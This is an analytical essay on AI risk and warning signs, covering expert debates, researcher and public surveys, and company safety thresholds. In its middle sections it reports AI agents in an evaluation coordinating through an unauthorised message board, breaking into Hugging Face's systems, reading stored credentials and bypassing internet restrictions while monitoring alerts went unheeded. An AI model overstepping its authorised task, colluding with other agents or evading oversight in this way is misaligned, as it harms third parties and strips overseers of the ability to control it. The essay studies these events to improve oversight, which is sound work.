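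If progress stays close to today's pace, their plan looks much better. Gradual disempowerment would also deserve more of the worry, because people would have many years to become dependent on AI. Rivals could keep up with the leading company, so a coup by its executives would be harder. But a slow pace would offer little protection against a misaligned system that waits before acting, and people would still stop understanding how AI works if they let it do the research.

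The danger of biological attacks depends less on whether automated research speeds up sharply. The models that worry Amodei are only a little better than existing ones, and ordinary progress could produce them. If AI improved faster in only some areas, hacking would probably become much more dangerous before biology did, since a computer can check whether an attack on software has worked.

### How to find out

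More data may not end the disagreement. Participants in CSET's workshop tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or a plateau, and they started from different assumptions about how research works. When AI takes over another task, the first group sees the feedback loop between AI and AI research getting stronger, while the second sees that an easy task has been automated and the hard ones remain.

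An experiment inside an AI company could distinguish between these views better than another survey. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents as the labour to save money. If teams with ten times as many agents but the same chips made much faster progress, that would suggest scarce computing power does little to slow research. If they were hardly any faster, an explosion driven by software alone would look unlikely. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

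Companies could also publish the indicators that Chan and colleagues want tracked, especially how they divide their research spending. There is currently no public data on the share that goes to AI labour. Outsiders could use these figures to check whether software is improving faster than extra chips and staff would explain.

The most direct evidence would be a series of doublings that kept getting shorter while the supply of chips stayed the same. If the first doubling took six months, the second would take 5.3 months at r = 1.2 and 7.1 months at r = 0.8, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in current estimates of software progress. The difference would be obvious by the fourth doubling, which would take 4.2 months at r = 1.2 and 10.1 months at r = 0.8. But at r = 1.2, the fourth doubling would end about 20 months after full automation began, when the software was already 16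 times as good. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the same evidence would arrive in less than four months, leaving people less time to act on it.

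## Would the danger be noticed in time, and would anyone act?

Even slow progress is dangerous if people don't recognise the danger, or recognise it but wait for somebody else to act. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that people who wait for a clear signal about AGI will, in the average case, do nothing "until after it's essentially over". But in 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni listed early signs to watch for and thought they would leave plenty of time to prepare. The AI incidents of 2026 are the best test so far of who was right.

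### Smoke without an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had each decided independently, at least one would have responded in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98). But in five of the eight groups nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student checked whether the others looked worried while trying to look calm themselves.

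A fire alarm solves this problem, even though smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. Everybody knows that everybody else has heard the alarm, so nobody feels foolish for walking out. Yudkowsky thinks there will be plenty of signs that AGI is coming but nothing that works like a fire alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign until the end. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people mostly learned that a machine could win at chess without general intelligence.

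Yudkowsky also doubts that experts would see AGI coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. Most of them had just agreed that AGI was very far off, but only two answered, both tentatively.

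These stories show that experts can miss a breakthrough, but not how often they do, since Yudkowsky chose cases in which one followed. A commenter on the essay gives a more general reason for doubt. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to wait 20 rolls, and you should still expect that just before the 1 comes up. If breakthroughs arrive like this, even a perfect forecaster can't warn anybody. But some AI abilities have improved fairly steadily, which makes them easier to predict than die rolls.

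So far the prediction about alarms has mostly held. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, many people used to think AGI would be imminent once AI could play Go, pass a Turing test, create art or drive a car. AI has now done all of these, and people still disagree about how close AGI is.

But people can see that an AI system has done something dangerous without agreeing about AGI. The same page distinguishes fire alarms from warning shots. A gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm if everybody agreed that human-level reasoning would soon follow. An AI system that tries to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot, and it could prompt action even while people still disagreed about AGI.

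### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni's article appeared in *MIT Technology Review*, and *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces it with a critic's comments. Etzioni called his signs canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. He gave four examples, and one has clearly appeared:

| Etzioni's sign | Situation in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI works out for itself what it needs to learn, and how | Partly. Agents complete many well-defined research tasks, but people still set the priorities. |
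| Cars drive themselves as well as people do | Partly. Driverless taxis operate in some cities, but not everywhere that people can drive. |
| AI does the whole job of a doctor | No. AI can do many of the separate tasks, but doctors remain responsible for patients. |
| AI holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic | Yes. |

In 2020, Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy was too large for his carry-on bag and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't tell him. Six years later, the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more persuasive than champion debaters.

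Etzioni thought that after a warning sign appeared, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. One of his signs, AI that can hold a conversation, has appeared, but researchers haven't agreed that it means anything. Yudkowsky expected this kind of dispute, in which a sceptic can say that conversation, like chess, turned out to require less intelligence than people had assumed.

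The critic agrees that an AI doctor would be a good sign that human-level AI is close, but thinks it would come too late. If a sign appears five years before human-level AI and preparation takes eight, people who wait for the sign before preparing will finish three years late. The critic compares this to funding disease control only once an epidemic has started. Earlier signs would leave more time but are easier to dismiss.

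A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests a partial solution. People respond to fire alarms largely because they have practised since childhood. A government could likewise choose a somewhat arbitrary sign in advance and rehearse its response, which would require agreement on what to do but not on what the sign proves.

By February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought the warning signs were already obvious. At a conference in Paris, he asked his audience to imagine that systems on the way to AGI had started failing safety tests and behaving dangerously. He was "sure we would respond to those big flashing warning signals", he said with evident irony, according to The Straits Times' *AI triggering ‘flashing warning signals’, researcher says*. His examples included agents that had escaped or plotted to escape human control. He also cited agents that had emailed him to say they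 were sentient, which were easier to dismiss.

### What OpenAI overlooked

Five months after Russell's speech, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal server. |
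| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and sees agents going online without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the message board and let the evaluation continue. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the server crash, and the security team investigates. |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server, which happens to erase the message board. The agents create a new one by the end of the day. |
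| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the evaluation. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and tells the public. |

Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

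Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

OpenAI had plenty of warning signs. Some of its staff had seen the message board about seven weeks before the company began stopping the evaluation, and the June alert came two weeks before the break-in. But the leaders who dealt with the server crash in July didn't know that the board existed or understand what it meant. In the 1968 experiment, everybody saw the smoke and waited for everybody else, whereas the OpenAI staff who had seen the board apparently weren't the people with the power to act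 on it. The June alert fits Yudkowsky's argument better, because staff looked at it and decided that it didn't justify stopping.

The independent investigators did not examine the signals of May and June. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days' work at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of what staff overlooked is therefore OpenAI's own, although OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident. The account is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe, but it may be incomplete.

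### Other incidents

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. The incidents went back to April, about three months before the disclosure, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reports that Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Perhaps the publicity around Hugging Face led both companies to look harder at their own tests and find these incidents.

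Smaller lapses are common enough to make serious ones hard to spot. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8%). At that rate, 10,000 runs would include about 800 that someone ought to examine. If nearly all of these were harmless, staff would learn to expect the same of the next one.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible for the attack and delayed some training. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic differed a lot in length:

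| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | From late September, with no end announced by 7 October |

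The figures for August come from Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic also halted cyber evaluations by outside testers.

Most of this work soon resumed. On 26 August, Axios reported that OpenAI was still delaying the release of Astra while it re-evaluated its safety practices. The company restarted its largest run two days later and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

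On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and within five days announced the much broader pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI says it will resume when it is confident that additional safeguards are in place.

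OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Shelving a release is better evidence that the company takes warnings seriously than a two-week pause in training, because the company gives up sales and lets competitors catch up.

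### A preview, or a badly run test?

*AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) calls the recent incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". A week later, Bengio told AFP that people like him had long expected this, and warned of agents able to enter any company's systems (The Straits Times, *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*). He said the destruction of humanity would be an extreme case, but shutting down a banking system would already be very serious.

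"Preview" is a reasonable word for what happened. For several weeks OpenAI couldn't correct or stop its agents because it didn't understand what they were doing. Once it understood, it could shut them down, so its loss of control was brief and limited.

Others see a more ordinary failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its products or its customers' data.

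The design of the test explains much of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards in order to measure what they could do, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others:

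(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had found the answer. They expected the scoring program to also check how they found it, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the extra effort didn't raise their scores.

Giving agents an acceptable way to abandon a task might have prevented much of this. But the test doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and sent unauthorised messages during earlier training, which had sometimes rewarded the probing. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

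Some agents also recognised that they were probably exceeding their task. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but that its goal was to find a solution. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes another agent that called a fellow agent's activity malicious, and says that this agent refused to take part. OpenAI can redesign its tests, but it can't stop customers from giving agents tasks that turn out to be impossible. If agents respond to those tasks in the same way, Bengio's reading is closer to the truth.

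### Did the warnings work?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and unlike most AI milestones, it led to a response. The company let outsiders investigate, strengthened its safeguards and, after the September incident, stopped far more work than it had in August. It also reacted faster in September, stopping the run and announcing a broad pause within five days. In the summer, it had begun stopping the evaluation 68 days after the first message on the board. This is encouraging, though the September incident was much smaller and may have been easier to understand.

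Yudkowsky's prediction that people will dispute every sign has held up too. On 14 September, two months after the attack, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times. The companies also resumed most of their work before they had good evidence that their new safeguards were adequate. The 20 September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

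The people involved missed the early signals, but the agents were clumsy enough to be discovered anyway. They crashed a server, interfered with one another and attacked a company that noticed and went public. A more capable group might do none of this. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". She would be right if developers only trained away the visible misbehaviour, but her view seems too pessimistic if weak systems keep making mistakes that expose what they are doing.

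The delay would also matter more if progress sped up, because a company that took 68 days to understand a problem might by then have trained several successors to the system that caused it.

The incidents of 2026 are fairly good evidence that companies will respond to an obvious breach, at least for a few weeks, but poor evidence that anyone would catch a system that hides its aims. They also have little bearing on gradual disempowerment, which may not produce a dramatic incident. A secretly planned coup might give no warning either. Someone who mainly fears one of these three dangers has less reason to rely on warning shots than someone who fears clumsy agents.

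### What record would settle the question?

Independent investigations would help most. METR wants investigators to establish which

 safeguards were active and whether agents deceived people, colluded, or would have gone further in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also wants them to find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedy would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but investigators could publish the basic facts sooner from a narrower one.

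The investigators would need more freedom than OpenAI gave METR and Redwood. The LessWrong commenter wants companies to give a neutral body the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have and let it decide what to publish. If companies won't do this voluntarily, the commenter thinks the law should require it after sufficiently severe incidents.

With comparable reports on every serious incident, people could track how long companies take to understand the first sign of a problem, and how long they then take to stop the system. If warnings work, both delays should shrink, companies should find more incidents before the victims do, and the same kind of failure should stop recurring after a fix. Yudkowsky's view will look more plausible if outsiders keep discovering the incidents, or if similar failures return whenever training resumes. The number of reported incidents would be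 a poor guide by itself, because it could rise as companies got better at finding them.

Companies could also test themselves without waiting for a real incident. A small team could secretly stage misbehaviour, such as agents passing messages where they shouldn't, and measure how long other staff took to notice and stop it. By the same calculation as for the 300 clean tests, catching all of the first 20 staged incidents would rule out only a miss rate above 14%, and only for the kinds of misbehaviour the team had thought to stage.

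## What researchers and the public say worries them most

How people respond to a warning depends partly on which danger they already have in mind. A legislator who mainly fears forged videos may not think it matters that AI agents are leaving each other messages on a server. Surveys can show how common each fear is, but most ask about kinds of harm, such as false information or weapons. Few ask which stage of AI development people expect to be most dangerous.

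### From takeover to automated research

A misaligned AI system seizing control was the most common fear among the 17 AI safety experts interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project published by the research group FAR AI. Asked how AI was most likely to cause an existential catastrophe, seven accepted this takeover story at least to some degree, and two rejected it. Others feared extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or a collapse of institutions. All 17 already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was available, so these numbers may understate the field's support for the takeover story.

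Two of the experts, Ajeya Cotra and David Krueger, also stressed the point at which AI becomes able to do AI research. Krueger later co-wrote *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

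Most of them feared automated AI research because of what it would lead to. In 18 interviews, people said it would amplify other dangers, and in 17 they worried that institutions couldn't adapt quickly enough. Only six raised the concentration of power. "It just speeds up other threat models", one participant said. So someone who mainly fears engineered viruses could be among the 20, because faster AI research might bring those viruses sooner.

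Participants who ranked the risk highly did not necessarily expect an intelligence explosion. Of the 25 participants, 20 ranked the risk highly and 16 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both.

The paper is less clear about secrecy. According to its abstract, 17 of 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the strongest research systems for their own use. But the results section counts only 20 clear answers about what companies would do. Ten people expected them to keep such systems internal, four expected a public release, and six expected something in between, such as selling a weaker version. Even adding the six to the ten gives only 16, not 17. The safer conclusion is that half of those with a clear view expected companies to keep the systems to themselves, and few expected a full release.

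### Who agreed to talk

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven took part. The share of all those invited who hold the majority's view could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the other 157 share it, to 97%, if all of them do. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but the interviews alone can't narrow it down much.

The way the interviewers found participants probably raised the figure, because people who choose to work on a subject usually think it matters. Seven participants had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviewers also asked participants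 to recommend people who might disagree with them, which should have reduced this bias a little.

The interviews may also have influenced the ranking, because participants discussed automated research at length, including the *AI 2027* scenario, before comparing it with other AI risks. They might have ranked a different risk first if the interviews had begun with half an hour on biological weapons. Claude sorted participants' positions for the paper's charts, and Field identified the themes without a second reader to check them.

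Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had improved in the meantime, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend an event on human extinction.

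Concern about automated research extends well beyond 25 people. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), the lead interviewer reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They chose to sign, so their number doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree. Signing also didn't require them to rank this danger above others.

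### Companies and universities

The clearest division in the interviews was between researchers at leading companies and those at universities. Most company researchers thought gradual improvements would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. All the company researchers said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI. One participant said that people in universities who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

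Field gives three explanations that participants offered. Believers may leave universities for AI companies, company researchers have watched their own systems beat expectations, and companies have to impress investors. Outsiders should give company researchers' views extra weight if the second explanation is the main one, but not otherwise. The interviews can't separate the three, because the same person may have joined a company as a believer, seen rapid progress there and acquired shares in it.

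One professor said academic culture encourages scepticism, because people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A professor in China said that people there also tended to doubt an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese companies were more interested in selling applications. Few participants came from outside the United States, so this is only weak evidence that the worry depends partly on where people live.

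Participants also disagreed about red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when AI crosses them. A precise limit is easier to enforce but fits the danger less well. For example, a government could ban models that score above 90% on a test of research skills. The ban might block a model that scores 95% but hardly speeds up research, and allow one that scores 80% but speeds it up enormously. Participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and feared that a limit might come too early and block useful work or too late to help.

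Supporters saw some value in a crude rule that everyone can understand. One former company researcher compared red lines to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Many of the sceptics preferred compulsory reporting, which would let governments watch the process without deciding in advance when to stop it. So even people who agree that automated research is the most dangerous stage may not want a rule that takes effect when it arrives.

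### What larger surveys find

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at top AI conferences since 2016. For AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, they answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account, reports how many found various scenarios for the next 30 years substantially or extremely concerning:

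| Scenario | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control people | 69–72% |
| AI increases inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI system has the wrong goals | 46% |
| An AI system causes a catastrophe | 43% |

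More of these researchers worry about terrorists and dictators using AI than about misaligned AI. But they could choose as many scenarios as they liked, and the question combines how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be. A researcher might worry about false information because she sees it every day and about a takeover because nobody could undo it, and both answers would count the same. None of the scenarios includes automated AI research, which is more a way of reaching several of them than a separate harm.

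Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Only 43% were substantially concerned about an AI system causing a catastrophe. The difference may arise because extinction could also result from a virus that somebody designed with AI, and because some people may not consider a 10% risk over an unlimited period a pressing concern.

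Existential risk looks like a minority worry when researchers are asked to name only their biggest concern. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), careless or inappropriate use (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1%).

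The 3% figure is easy to misread because O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into about 50 categories, and even the largest contains barely a tenth of them. They counted "alignment and control" (4%) and the concentration of power (3.9%) separately. Together, the three categories cover most of the disasters in this debate and include at most about 11% of answers, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is still a small minority, but it is about as large as the group most worried about malicious use.

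Someone can, without contradiction, give a 10% chance of extinction and name misinformation as her biggest worry, so the surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. But their designers disagree about what is worth asking. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction hides other ways of thinking about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar complaint about the 2023 edition. Katja Grace, the project's leader, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

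Low response rates weaken both surveys. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. In O'Donovan's survey, 7.6% of those invited started the questionnaire, and the final sample was 4.3% of those invited. Both surveys also include relatively few people from the leading companies. AI Impacts suspects this is because those companies now publish less. In O'Donovan's survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Both surveys date from 2024, before AI agents had broken into anyone's servers.

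*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to comparing dangers directly. In late 2025, 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power, chosen by 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5% (3 ÷ 24), so experts chose the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict. This is the best survey evidence for putting misuse and seizures of power first, though a five-year limit favours dangers that people can already picture.

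Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes an October 2026 survey in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI risks, including self-improving AI. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet most respondents thought the greatest risks came from how people use AI and how its spread affects society. Because the sample was small, the 30% figure could be off by about nine percentage points through chance alone.

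Automated research is the leading fear in a group that Field and colleagues mostly selected for its interest in the subject. In broader groups, misuse usually ranks above takeover. The specialists could still be right, because someone who studies image recognition may have given extinction little thought. But with the groups divided, nobody can claim to speak for "AI researchers" when naming the most dangerous moment.

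### What the public fears

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News poll, conducted by YouGov, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same poll, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. At least a tenth of respondents therefore thought loss of control at least somewhat likely but did not say the same about the destruction of humanity.

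Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. An accurate headline could therefore say that 63% see at least a moderate risk or that 37% see at least a significant one. Asked what to do, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% to continue it. A pause had more support on the left (58%) than on the right (44%), but 17% of each side considered destruction almost certain.

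People answering these questions didn't have to choose between dangers, so we can't tell from their answers whether extinction worries anyone more than losing a job. An older British survey allows a rough comparison. In 2023 the Office for National Statistics gave people a list of possible harms to "people's lives" and asked which ones AI might cause. O'Donovan and colleagues put the same question to AI researchers, and both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service. The phrase "people's lives" may have made respondents think of everyday problems, just as a question about the destruction of humanity makes them think of extinction.

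The two groups disagree much more about the benefits. In the same comparison, 28% of the British public thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 9% of researchers. Yet Portfolio cites a forecasting study in which the public expected less progress than experts on 71% of questions. Much of the public's pessimism may therefore have little to do with an imminent intelligence explosion, since people can dislike what AI is doing to their jobs or news feeds without expecting it to get much better.

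### Do stories of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Critics such as Gebru and Bender fear that talk of future disasters distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. Participants read news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits.

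The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't reduce their worry about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards, and their sample was large enough that they would probably have noticed a big drop in concern about immediate harms.

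Still, reading a few headlines in an online survey is much less exposure than watching weeks of television coverage. The experiments also measured what people said they cared about, and people can care about two things without giving up either, whereas a newspaper with one technology reporter has to choose which story she covers. The results are good evidence that frightening headlines don't directly make readers indifferent to present harms, but they don't show how editors or governments divide their attention.

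### After Jacob Coxon resigned

Coverage of extinction risk increased sharply in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In a related post, Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

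One of Coxon's posts had 24.1 million views within about two days, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says his thread "soon dominated headlines and cable news". CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios all reported Hubinger's estimate. Journalists then looked for other insiders. On 10 September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". Five days later, TIME's *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credited Coxon's resignation with drawing attention to AI safety.

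These descriptions come from the news outlets themselves, and a count of articles before and after 8 September would be better evidence. The debate had already intensified after the Hugging Face attack in July, so Coxon didn't start it. The change seems to be that reporters treated the private fears of AI company staff as news. The nonprofit Palisade Research later released interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

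Such interviews are a poor guide to what most staff think. The Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented, as Palisade admits. But Hubinger's figure was less unusual than the headlines suggested. Nearly two years earlier, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey had also given 10%, though that question covered disempowerment as well as extinction and had no ten-year limit.

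The coverage included doubters. CBS News quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said today's systems are nowhere near matching people's general abilities. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought reaching that level would take years, if not decades. But West also said people should pay attention to AI that can learn independently and act on what it learns. His concern is similar to Coxon's, though he expects the danger later.

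It is unclear whether any of this changed public opinion. Public First began its poll five days after Coxon's announcement, but measuring a change would require answers to the same questions from August. The Yahoo poll can't provide that comparison because its question was about the likelihood of destruction, not the size of the risk. It does show that many Americans were worried long before they could have heard of Coxon.

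## How the choice of moment shapes company rules, laws and treaties

Surveys can show a government which dangers people fear, but a rule also needs a trigger that somebody can check. Anthropic built its first safety policy, in 2023, on what it calls if-then commitments, under which the company adds stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability. People can agree on such a rule without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. They still need a way to measure whether a model has reached that level, which is often hardest for the moments people fear most.

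In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo ranked the problems that come with building superintelligence. He put loss of control first, followed by concentrated power, a third world war, lost jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons. Yet the thresholds for loss of control are among the vaguest, while those for biological weapons are among the most concrete.

| Feared moment | Measurable trigger | Rule or proposal that uses it | What it misses |
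|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | AI could replace a company's research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed | Anthropic's safety policy | Smaller accelerations, and the loss of oversight that comes before them |
| A system can overpower humanity | None that people agree on | A bill in Congress to ban superintelligence | Weaker systems with enough access or enough copies |
| A few people can kill many | AI significantly helps people with basic training to make a weapon | Thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI | Open models from developers without such rules |
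| A few people can seize power | Company insiders can get round the limits on a model's use | Anthropic's recommendations to the industry | Governments, and companies that ignore the advice |
| Society comes to depend on AI | AI supplies a growing share of state revenue | A proposed tax on AI use | Lost skills, and power that doesn't depend on money |
| No special moment | A serious incident has happened | California's incident reports | Disasters that leave no second chance |

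### Thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives the most detailed definition of the threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

The threshold also applies if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold total gain. Because gains compound, doubling that pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year, not an 18-fold gain.

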